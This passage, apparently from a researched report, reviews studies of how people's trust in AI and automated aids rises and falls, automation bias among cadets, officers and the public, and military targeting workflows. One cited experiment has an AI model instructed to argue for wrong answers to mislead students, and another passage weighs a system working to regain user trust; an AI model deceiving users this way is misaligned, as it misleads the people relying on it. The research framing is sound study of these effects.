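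Nuclear warning leaves leaders little time, since a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. AI might detect a launch sooner, but leaders would still need to verify the warning because a false alarm could start a nuclear war, and that could use up the minutes gained. Adding staff would not give them more time before the missile arrives, nor would it have given the warship's crew more than 17 seconds.

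With a list of buildings, by contrast, if officers have 20 seconds for each because their superiors want more targets by evening, the hurry is a fault of procedure and staffing, which commanders can correct. Kahn makes a more general version of this reply. She agrees that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, but notes that militaries have unusual control over their users through testing, doctrine, procedures and training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives some support for this view, since it finds that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, all of which a commander can influence.

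Amoroso and colleagues propose software that slows the user down at high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility, and training that teaches scepticism about the system as well as how to operate it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would name one accountable person for each engagement and require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting. In the hypothetical unit, reviewing each target for ten minutes at each of three stages would take 500 hours a day. Requiring these reviews without providing enough people to do them would recreate the queue that Hill and Gerras describe.

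A commander who can't find more reviewers can still shorten the list. Five people working eight hours each can review 240 recommendations a day at ten minutes apiece. At the slow review's rates, the unit would carry out about 205 correct attacks and five wrong ones a day, compared with 882 correct and 80 wrong under the 20-second review. The shorter list would leave more correct targets alone, and some of them will have moved or fired by the next morning. A commander whose enemy is firing from many of those targets may find that unacceptable, but one choosing from a list of fixed buildings can usually wait.

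## How trust rises and falls with use

The share of a system's errors that a reviewer catches changes over time, partly because the reviewer's trust in the system changes. *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) describes experiments with a simulated industrial plant in which operators watched the automation less closely the more they trusted it. Trust can also drop sharply after one bad error, so that people stop using a good system.

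### Before the first recommendation

People form an opinion of a system before they use it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, lists reputation and gossip among the influences on that opinion, along with the organisation, the culture and a person's general readiness to trust. A new analyst in a targeting unit might form a first opinion from a training course, a manufacturer's demonstration or the outgoing shift's complaints about the software.

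Users' first opinion of an automated aid may be too favourable. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003), students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from an automated aid. They initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

One theory held that trust in a machine rests first on faith, then on the machine's dependability and finally on its predictability. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the 1996 plant experiments with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. So the order in which trust develops is unsettled, and the older plant results should be read with some caution.

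### What a success or a failure changes

The psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray did much of the early work on how trust changes during use. In their experiments, operators could run a simulated pasteurization plant by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. In one, the automation failed twice in 50 trials. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites that experiment among several in which a failure lowered trust more than a success raised it, and reports the same result from newer data.

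Lee and Moray also built a statistical model in which current trust depends on trust a moment earlier, how well the task is going, and whether the automation has just failed. Because earlier trust carries forward, a fault can still affect trust after it ends.

Trust also depends on the user's own performance. In the 2021 study, the automation's successes raised trust more when the person had failed at the same task. There was weaker evidence that its failures lowered trust more when the person had succeeded. An analyst who missed a launcher under netting will probably be impressed if the software found it. If the software calls an obvious bus a launcher, she may wonder why she needs it. The errors that lower trust most are therefore likely to be the ones people would catch anyway. If the software correctly recognises a lorry but the lorry is not a lawful target, trust may not fall at all,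 because nobody notices the mistake.

People also seem slower to stop relying on themselves than on a machine. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) disrupted manual control in some trials and automatic control in others. Very few operators switched to automatic control when their manual control was failing, even when staying with it led to a catastrophic failure. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators switched to manual.

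Users can also be wrong about whether a system is improving. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) showed people a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in pictures. Some participants only marked whether the system was right, while others had to adjust the boxes. Those who adjusted the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. Everyone thought it became less accurate over time, although its accuracy never changed. In a second task, sorting texts by topic, people thought the system was getting better, but its accuracy was again constant.

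An analyst who has to redraw the software's outlines might therefore stay more sceptical than one who clicks "correct". That could help a unit that trusts its software too much, but it wouldn't make her trust accurate, since the participants who did the extra work underestimated the system.

### Trust as a running score

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned these findings into a simple model. It represents a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. Two positive numbers, α and β, determine the curve's shape. The model's prediction is the mean of the curve:

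trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person believed beforehand. The two weights and two starting values differ from person to person, and Guo and Yang estimate them from the trust people report.

Suppose an analyst starts undecided, with α and β both at 2, and gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 5.

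| Stage | α | β | Trust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before use | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 20 successes | 22 | 2 | 0.92 |
| After one failure | 22 | 7 | 0.76 |
| After 55 further successes | 77 | 7 | 0.92 |

One failure undoes more than a third of the trust the analyst gained from 20 successes, and she needs 55 more successes to return to her earlier level of 0.92. A second failure at that point would lower her trust only to 0.87, because the record is longer by then, but she would again need 55 successes to recover.

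Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' alerts were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's trust, Guo and Yang combined data from the other 38 with that person's first ten reports and one further report every ten trials. The typical error was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale. A version of Lee and Moray's model had an error of 0.101 and a third model 0.139, though Guo and Yang had modified both of these models to work with the available data.

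For most people, failures carried more weight than successes, and α generally started higher than β, so participants tended to begin with a favourable view. But the model didn't fit everyone. Some people's trust swung far more than it predicted, and four participants reported almost no trust throughout. A commander who knows only the average trust in a unit could miss both groups.

The model also shows where trust settles. If the system succeeds in a fraction r of its tasks, and s and f are the weights of a success and a failure, trust approaches

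rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

With the analyst's weights, software that is right 95% of the time ends up with a trust score of about 0.79. That isn't necessarily too low. Participants in the drone experiment rated the system's reliability separately from their trust, so a trust score is not an estimate of how often the system is right. Giving failures more weight also makes sense when one failure can kill a family. The model describes how trust changes, not how much testing would justify a given level of it.

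### What the model leaves out

The order of events does not affect the final score, so a failure on the first day leaves the analyst with the same trust as one on the last day, provided the totals match. Order may affect real users' trust, however. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes research on repeated legal decisions in which the timing of errors, the AI's accuracy and the type of explanation it gave all affected trust.

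The model also gives every failure the same weight. A wrong label on an empty shed surely matters less to a crew than a strike on its own troops or a rescue by the automatic collision-avoidance system covered in a later section.

The Beta model also leaves out hearsay. *TIP* (2023) extends it to teams by letting one person's trust change after a teammate reports theirs. The listener compares the teammate's trust with their own earlier trust and updates accordingly. The extended model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully, which is doubtful where rank is involved. If a colonel who championed the software asks a lieutenant about it in front of the staff, the other lieutenants will hear an answer that may reveal little about what their colleague thinks.

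Workload can change how much operators rely on a system, regardless of how much they trust it. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a tired analyst in a targeting unit may accept recommendations she doubts because checking them would take all night.

### Repair after an error

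In the Beta model, only further successes restore trust, but an explanation can work faster. Dzindolet and colleagues found that students who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when the extra trust was unwarranted.

A useful explanation would tell people when to expect the error. An analyst who is told that the software confuses buses with troop carriers when the sun is low can trust it at noon and check it at dusk. Lee and See call this specificity, meaning that trust attaches to a particular function or mode rather than to the machine as a whole. Telling the analyst only that the engineers have looked into it may restore just as much trust, but it gives her no reason to check one image more carefully than another.

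*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* summarises a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time, although they recognised its imperfections. This result is more hopeful than the students' reaction to the aid's first errors. The professionals were using the system in their own field, which may have helped them tell tolerable faults from serious ones.

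Guo and Yang suggest that a household robot could detect an unexpected fall in its owner's trust and try to regain it. This would be a bad idea in a targeting system unless someone first established that the fall was a mistake. If the software has begun to misidentify vehicles, the analyst's lower trust protects the people in them.

### When nobody learns the right answer

All these accounts of learning assume that users find out whether the system was right. Guo and Yang list this as a limitation of their model, which requires a clear success or failure immediately after each task.

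*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without that information. Undergraduates answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them by text with an AI model. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the model argue for the correct answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to the model's answer.

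In the first experiment, students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those with the accurate assistant adopted its answer, compared with 61% of those whose assistant had been wrong in all four earlier conversations. In the second experiment, which withheld the correct answers, the figures were 90% and 89%, so four consecutive wrong answers made almost no difference to how many students adopted the fifth.

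A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. This time, the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so following the assistant was a mistake.

| Assistant's record in conversation | Followed its wrong answer, with feedback | Followed its wrong answer, without feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

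The difference between 38% and 48% could have been due to chance. With feedback, students learned to resist the bad assistant, but many who had seen a good record abandoned a correct answer they had been almost sure of. Accurate feedback about past performance made students better judges of the assistant overall but didn't protect them from its first error.

Some of these figures probably overstate what would happen in a targeting unit, because reading a ranked target list doesn't involve arguing with an assistant. Other students in the third experiment, who saw only a one-line statement of the assistant's answer, followed it 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversation. The pattern was still similar. With feedback, 25% followed a previously accurate source and 6% a previously wrong one, while without feedback the figures were 19% and 16%.

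Officers also know their field better than students know quiz questions, and people who know a subject can judge some answers without feedback. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, when students disagreed with the assistant on questions they felt sure about, it persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. They could evidently spot some bad arguments. But without feedback, they didn't become more or less willing to follow the assistant as the conversations went on.

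People who get little feedback on how accurate software is may judge it by other signs. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research in which these shortcuts led to both too much and too little reliance. One obvious shortcut is to trust software that agrees with one's own judgement. If an analyst and her software both mistake buses for troop carriers, each agreement will make her more confident in the error.

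### What sets the speed in war

How fast trust changes depends heavily on how often the system is used. In the Beta example, trust rose from 0.50 to 0.92 after 20 successes. A unit that receives 1,000 recommendations a day could see that many within an hour, while the crew of a defensive gun that fires once a month would need 20 months. The first unit will form a firm opinion from only a week of weather and enemy tactics, and the gun crew may still be relying on what their instructor told them.

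Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory may come late, depend on several causes at once or never come at all. All three can happen after a strike. Ground troops may not reach the site for months. If the site was empty, the software may have been wrong, or the vehicle may have left while the recommendation waited for approval. And if the strike burned everything in the building, nobody may ever find out who was inside.

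Missing feedback does the most damage when a unit counts an unknown result as a success. Suppose the lorry software is right 70% of the time in the town, and the unit attacks everything it recommends. If the analyst learns of every error, her trust will settle at about 0.32. If she learns of only one error in ten and counts the rest as hits, the software will appear to be right 97% of the time, and her trust will settle at about 0.87. That is higher than the 0.79 it reached in the desert, where the software was right 95% of the time and she knew about every mistake. If she left unknown results out of the count, her trust would move more slowly, but it wouldn't rise because of strikes nobody had checked.

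The errors a unit hears about are probably not a representative sample. If the software labels a launcher a civilian lorry and the launcher fires, the unit will hear about it within minutes. But when the software labels a civilian lorry a launcher, the people who know it was a lorry may be dead or on the other side of the front. A unit that learns mainly from missed launchers has a reason to lower the threshold and little reason to raise it. Refused recommendations are also hard to learn from, because no strike follows and often nobody checks what the object was.

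Testing before deployment can't fully replace this information. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) warn that systems that might advise leaders on whether to resort to force may be impossible to test realistically until people have made the decisions and experienced the consequences. If the same is true of a targeting system, its first months of use are also its most realistic test, and a unit that doesn't investigate its strikes loses the results of that test.

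Rotating personnel can speed up learning or erase what was learned. Under the same weights, an analyst who has seen the software succeed 200 times and fail twice has a trust of 0.94. If the software then gets three of the next ten vehicles wrong, her trust falls only to 0.89. A newcomer who starts undecided and sees the same ten results ends up at 0.35. The newcomer reacts faster because she has no long record of successes to outweigh the errors. But newcomers don't know which faults the departing unit discovered unless someone wrote them down, and they may adopt that unit's confidence without having its experience.

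A software update creates much the same problem as a move into the town. The analyst's score carries over, although part of the record behind it describes the old version. Guo and Yang's model assumes the machine's ability stays constant, so it gives no basis for deciding when to discount old evidence. Participants in Honeycutt and colleagues' study saw changes in accuracy that hadn't happened, which suggests a unit shouldn't rely on its own impressions to judge an update. The unit could run the new version on old cases with known answers and tell the analysts how many the software got wrong.

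Pressure from superiors can lead officers to approve more of the software's recommendations without trusting it more. If a commander wants twice as many targets by evening, officers may approve recommendations they would otherwise have questioned. The next rotation may then take the extra approvals in the log as evidence that experienced people found the software reliable. The same pressure may discourage anyone from reporting a bad strike. Balis and O'Neill consider the organisation the hardest, and arguably the most critical, place to build appropriate trust. Training individual analysts would not fix the problem in this example, because the commander controls both the pace and the reports.

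### Whether "trust" is the right word

Some critics would stop applying the concept of trust to AI. Balis and O'Neill cite the complaint that machines have no motives, as well as an argument by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson that nobody needs to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it for accountability and people can answer for its failures. On this view, talk of trust draws attention away from the people who chose and used the system. The warning is fair, because if a strike kills the wrong people, blaming the officer for trusting the system too much may excuse the commander who gave him 20 seconds to decide.

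Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a different objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, arguing that calibrating trust requires a known right answer and a fixed problem, which many important decisions lack. A vehicle either is or isn't a launcher, even if nobody finds out which, but the choice to attack now, wait for the vehicle to leave the village or do something else depends on goals and alternatives that the software may not represent at all. An officer whose trust in the software's labels is perfectly calibrated could therefore still make a terrible decision about whether to attack.

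One reply to the critics is that researchers can measure reliance without mentioning trust. They can give officers a mix of right and wrong recommendations and count how many of each the officers accept. Jones and colleagues' main measure was of this kind. Benk and Sokol describe a more formal method from decision theory, which compares people's use of advice with the best possible use. They object that this method also requires an agreed problem with known values for each outcome. That requirement limits the method, but it still applies to much of target identification.

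Measuring reliance alone, however, would miss what users believe about the system. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. An officer who approves recommendations only because of an order will probably start checking again once the commander lifts it, but nobody could predict that from the log. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, students who received no feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one, but followed both equally.

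There is also some evidence that people's stated trust in a machine helps predict how they use it, even if the machine has no goodwill toward them. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants in each group switched from approval to rejection after talking to an AI. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and only modestly. *The dynamics of trust* compares automated and human partners in simulated process control. People's trust was related to how they divided the work in the same way for both, though the link was weaker for human partners.

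Motives still matter somewhat, because people build, supply and sometimes tamper with these systems. In the first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked students why the assistant had been wrong. The students gave nearly equal ratings to honest error and deliberate instruction to mislead, although the assistant had in fact been instructed to mislead them. An analyst whose software starts missing launchers would have the same difficulty telling a bad update from enemy interference, and a record of her reliance on the software couldn't show which was the cause.

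## Experiments with cadets, officers and the public

Much of the research on automation bias has used students, online workers or pilots, who may not behave like the officers who approve strikes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a test that members of the public had already taken. Both groups identified aircraft, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets followed the AI's wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The paper suggests that military education helps explain the difference, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the difference.

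### The aircraft test

Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They started with five untimed practice rounds and found out after each one whether they were right. Ten timed rounds followed, with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In the first five timed rounds, the picture always showed enough to work out the answer. The other five were harder, and a picture could hide one of the three features completely.

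After the participant answered, a message usually gave the view of "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst". It described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, regardless of how the message described the adviser.

The public took the test in 2022 as part of a larger survey in nine countries, and the cadets took it in May 2025. To make the groups more alike, Kahn and colleagues kept only the 702 members of the public who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, because in the harder ones nobody could check the advice against the picture.

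| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| AI was right, but the person did not change to its answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

### What the percentages count

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and following it could not cause an error. The 8.3% and 18.2% are shares of only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. They come from a statistical model of 870 such rounds, which adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI. The second pair is roughly double the first, as expected if about half the advice was wrong.

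The second pair is more useful for judging how often people follow a bad recommendation. The margins of error, 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, don't overlap, but the cadets' figure is based on about 20 errors.

Neither pair gives the share of wrong identifications that would get past a reviewer. Suppose a cadet mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy and the AI then makes the same mistake. The cadet keeps the first answer, so the study records no automation bias, but in combat the friendly aircraft would be in as much danger as if the AI had changed the cadet's mind.

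The aversion figures are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted a person as averse when the AI was right and the person didn't switch to its answer. They acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. A bigger problem is that many of these people probably agreed with the AI from the start. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice, so about 1,580 of the easier rounds should have included it. The paper analyses 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer.

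If the AI was right in half of those rounds, both groups "rejected" its correct advice about 90% of the time. It's hard to believe that so many people distrusted it. Someone who correctly answers "friendly", sees the AI give the same answer and doesn't change theirs hasn't rejected its advice.

The near-tie between 44.4% and 45.1% is therefore weak evidence that the groups were equally willing to accept a correction. Kahn and colleagues, who had predicted less aversion among cadets, took the tie as a sign that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to take good advice. That may be true, but testing it would require counting only the rounds in which the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong.

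The paper also gives two different sets of figures for how often people changed their answers after any advice, right or wrong. Its tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. The public switched more often in both sets, so that finding is fairly safe, but the actual rates are uncertain.

### Whether training explains the gap

West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and working with AI. Kahn and colleagues think this may have made the cadets better judges of when to follow the software, but say they can't prove it. The cadets also differed from the public in several other ways that could produce the same result.

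One difference between the groups was their skill at the task. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing when there are only two possible answers. A person who is guessing has good reason to listen to an algorithm that has supposedly been tested extensively, so much of what the study counts as bias in the public may have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer.

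Practice scores had no measurable effect in the statistical model, which counts against this explanation. But five rounds measure skill only crudely, since someone who guesses every time has a 50% chance of getting at least three right. Adjusting for these scores therefore probably removes only part of the difference in ability.

The tests were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because recognising a tail shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and the average person's knowledge of AI probably hasn't changed much. But they also attribute some of the cadets' higher scores for AI knowledge and experience to the spread of AI tools since 2022. If familiarity with AI makes people better at handling its advice, as they believe, some of the cadets' advantage may come from being tested later.

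The cadets were also a selected group. They had won places at a military academy, and 45% of the 529 invited completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit. The public sample came from nine countries, and the model doesn't adjust for country. Cadets were more likely than the public sample to be men (72%, compared with 43%) and to have studied science or engineering (59%, compared with 36%). The academy's theme for that academic year was "The Human and the Machine", so the cadets may have been thinking about the subject more than usual.

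The study's data give little support to the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. In the study's statistical model, people's AI knowledge and experience had no measurable relationship to how many wrong recommendations they followed. General military training in making decisions might still help, but nobody measured its effect separately.

Overall trust in AI doesn't explain the gap either. On a 0-to-1 scale, cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59. But the groups differed on one statement that seems closer to the task, that AI is on balance more accurate than humans. More of the public agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 percentage points, while more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 points.

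A stronger study would randomly assign cadets from the same academy in the same year to take the aircraft test either before or after the relevant training. A difference between the groups would then be much easier to attribute to the training.

Even that experiment would measure only quick, separate choices. After the practice rounds, no one learned whether the AI had been right, so the test can't show how trust develops with use. The AI was also wrong far more often than a unit would tolerate in its targeting software. The vigilance experiments suggest that a cadet who resists a wrong answer in the fourth round might miss one after months of nearly perfect advice. The test also couldn't measure what people miss when the software fails to flag something.

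### Knowing a little about AI

The public's answers came from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024). It surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to overestimate their understanding and rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about the right amount. This pattern is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence.

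Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity from news or acquaintances, and experience using AI or writing software. They estimated how often people at each level changed their answers after receiving AI advice.

| Background measure | Switching at lowest level | Switching at peak | Switching at highest level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
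| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined score | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four rows rise and then fall, as the theory predicts. But the figures measure how often people switched their answer after AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one counts the same as switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. The figures therefore can't show that people in the middle relied on AI too much, or that people at the top relied on it appropriately. The best-informed people switched less often than the least informed (16% compared with 20%), so by this measure alone they look more averse to AI.

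The right-hand end of the curve is probably also based on few people. The average combined score was 0.23 out of 1, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both knowledge questions completely right.

People in the survey also switched about three percentage points more often when the task was harder, and about one point less often for each practice round they had got right. They relied more on advice when they had less to go on, which is sensible and makes a high switching rate harder to interpret as a bias. This pattern also supports the suspicion that skill accounts for some of the cadets' advantage.

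Kahn and colleagues argue that West Point cadets sit further along this curve than young people in general, because the cadets' combined score averaged 0.41, against 0.25 for young people in general. On this theory, a course that gives officers only a little knowledge of AI could make them worse at using it. That would be worth testing before an army puts thousands of people through such a course, but the test would have to count errors instead of switches.

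### What officers say they would trust

Cadets have little experience of command. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed more senior officers at his own college and the Naval War College. The services draw many future generals and admirals from the students at these colleges. Earlier research had covered Australian and Korean soldiers, but according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, it was more descriptive than experimental and didn't address trust between people and machines in war.

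*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a survey in which each officer read one of five scenarios. Four combined tactical or strategic decisions with human or machine oversight, and a baseline scenario specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. Officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five.

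Officers' trust was lowest for strategic decisions under machine oversight, at 18.8% below the baseline, compared with 10.5% below under human oversight. But their support for tactical AI under machine oversight was about 6.5% higher than for the baseline technology, and it exceeded their trust in that AI. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace kinds of warfare that go against their preferences.

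An officer can, without contradiction, want a drone she doesn't fully trust if the alternative is to send soldiers into the building, just as a missile-defence crew may rely on a system it distrusts. But the finding means that a service can't treat officers' support for buying a system as evidence that they trust it. Lushenko describes the group as a convenience sample, so the percentages may not hold for US officers in general.

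In his second experiment, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) tested what would earn officers' trust. He used a conjoint design, in which each respondent rates several imagined systems whose features vary at random. Comparing the average ratings for systems with and without a feature shows how much that feature matters. Each officer rated nine systems that US Army forces might use in a large war. The systems varied in nine features, including precision, autonomy, civilian casualties, soldiers saved and regulation. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

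Civilian casualties had the largest effect on officers' trust. Average trust fell by 0.31, to 0.47, when casualties rose from the lowest level (0 to 2) to the highest. Raising precision from moderate to maximum increased average trust from 0.59 to 0.70. Average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always increase trust. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, and US regulation raised it almost as much. Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no clear difference.

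Some features affected trust more in combination. Full autonomy reduced trust by a further 0.12 when the system's purpose was to carry out strikes. One officer wanted precision above 95% for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. Officers' ratings were fairly stable. When Lushenko showed them the same scenario before and after the nine ratings, their answers matched 87% of the time.

The officers rated imaginary systems, and the scenarios gave them information they would often lack. No factor in the experiment affected trust more than the number of civilians a system harmed, but an officer who never learns that number can't lose trust because of it. The results show more about what officers would want to know about a system than about how their trust would change if they used it.

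Lushenko presents the study as evidence about strategic decisions, such as those in a crisis. But his scenario, which he asked about in the survey, involved Army forces using a new technology against an enemy of similar strength, and didn't mention advising leaders on strategy. He argues that senior officers probably apply much the same considerations at every level, and suggests that researchers who disagree could repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. His wording is more relevant to the question of limits on weapons than a strategic scenario would be.

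### What the public would accept

People who never use a targeting system can still influence which ones their governments allow. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI.

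The three non-lethal uses were finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The three lethal uses were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention. Support was lower for the lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

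The item that came last described a "defense system" that attacks enemy units on a battlefield. Its low position despite this very favourable description of an autonomous weapon suggests a strong objection. But for the lethal uses that involved a human, the survey didn't specify how long that person would have to consider a target or what evidence they would see. People who accept AI suggestions for attacks may be imagining a careful review, and their answers don't show whether they would accept a 20-second one.

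The belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support for military AI in general, followed by readiness to use military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous lethal use. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest this may be because some of them consider it a strategic necessity.

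Jungherr and colleagues conclude that everyday experience of AI may influence opinion more than fear of killer robots does. But their survey measured people's beliefs about AI's benefits and risks, and those beliefs may come from the news as much as from using AI. If recruits form their first impressions in the same way, some will arrive at a targeting unit with a favourable view of its software that is unrelated to how well it identifies targets.

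The answers also depended on where people lived. Distrust of Russia was associated with greater support for military AI in Europe, as was trust in the United States among respondents in Britain and the United States itself. The survey didn't include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where respondents would have had more direct experience of war.

### What improves calibration

Kahn and colleagues emphasise training, but their comparison can't show whether it helps or by how much. Other measures have had clearer tests, mostly on people who were not soldiers.

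Telling cadets how thoroughly a system had been tested had some effect on them. According to the figures in the paper's text, they changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. In the comparison group of young people, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%, a difference that chance could explain. Across all 9,000 adults in the earlier survey, the better description raised the rate at which people changed their answers after AI advice by only 1.7 percentage points.

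Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, and it would often be sensible in a real unit. It did not help in the experiment, because the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The same habit could mislead an officer who uses software in a town after it passed extensive tests in the desert.

A description of testing is also vaguer than a disclosed error rate. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which the accuracy people observed often influenced their trust and reliance more than the accuracy they had read about. A disclosed error rate may therefore matter most in the first days, before users have seen much of the system. It could then lose influence just as users' own impressions start to mislead them, for instance because nobody checks the strikes.

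Ventura and colleagues' own experiment tested a more specific kind of disclosure. They asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to judge an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Every participant saw the AI's score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how reliable that assessment was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. In the briefing beforehand, one group saw no examples, and others saw examples of confident assessments, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's answer a great deal.

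Only this last briefing reliably affected calibration, and only when people rated individual cases rather than the system as a whole. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained much more of the variation than the briefing did. The wording of a commander's warning may therefore matter less than the cases users see.

Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases. The participants never found out the correct diagnoses, so this is consistent with the quiz experiments, in which students without feedback failed to learn which assistant to resist. The participants also had trouble separating their trust in an assessment from how accurate they thought it was, so questionnaires about trust may partly measure expected accuracy.

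A targeting course could copy the warning by showing analysts a picture of a lorry that the software labels correctly, then the same picture turned a few degrees and labelled "launcher". This would at least show them one way the software fails. Ventura and colleagues did not test whether the warning makes people refuse more bad recommendations, because they measured ratings rather than decisions to follow or reject the AI.

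The experiment doesn't show whether explanations help, because all participants saw the same explanatory map. In earlier research that Ventura and colleagues cite, explanations raised trust without reliably improving decisions.

There is better evidence for making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Besides reducing over-reliance, it could improve the joint performance of person and AI in other experiments that Ventura and colleagues cite, even when the AI also gave explanations. The aircraft test used this procedure, since everyone identified the aircraft before the advice appeared. The cadets might have followed wrong advice more than 8.3% of the time if the AI's label had been on the picture from the start, as it would be on many targeting screens. Showing half of the next group of cadets the label first would measure how much of the resistance to wrong advice came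 from answering first.

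## Air defence crews and fighter pilots

The cadets and civilians in the aircraft test had seconds to answer, but a wrong answer harmed nobody. Warship and missile crews have had to make the same decision, friendly or hostile, about real aircraft, using automation much older than today's AI. Three of their mistakes, one in 1988 and two in 2003, killed 293 people.

### The Vincennes and Flight 655

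On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The cruiser shot it down seven minutes later, killing all 290 people aboard.

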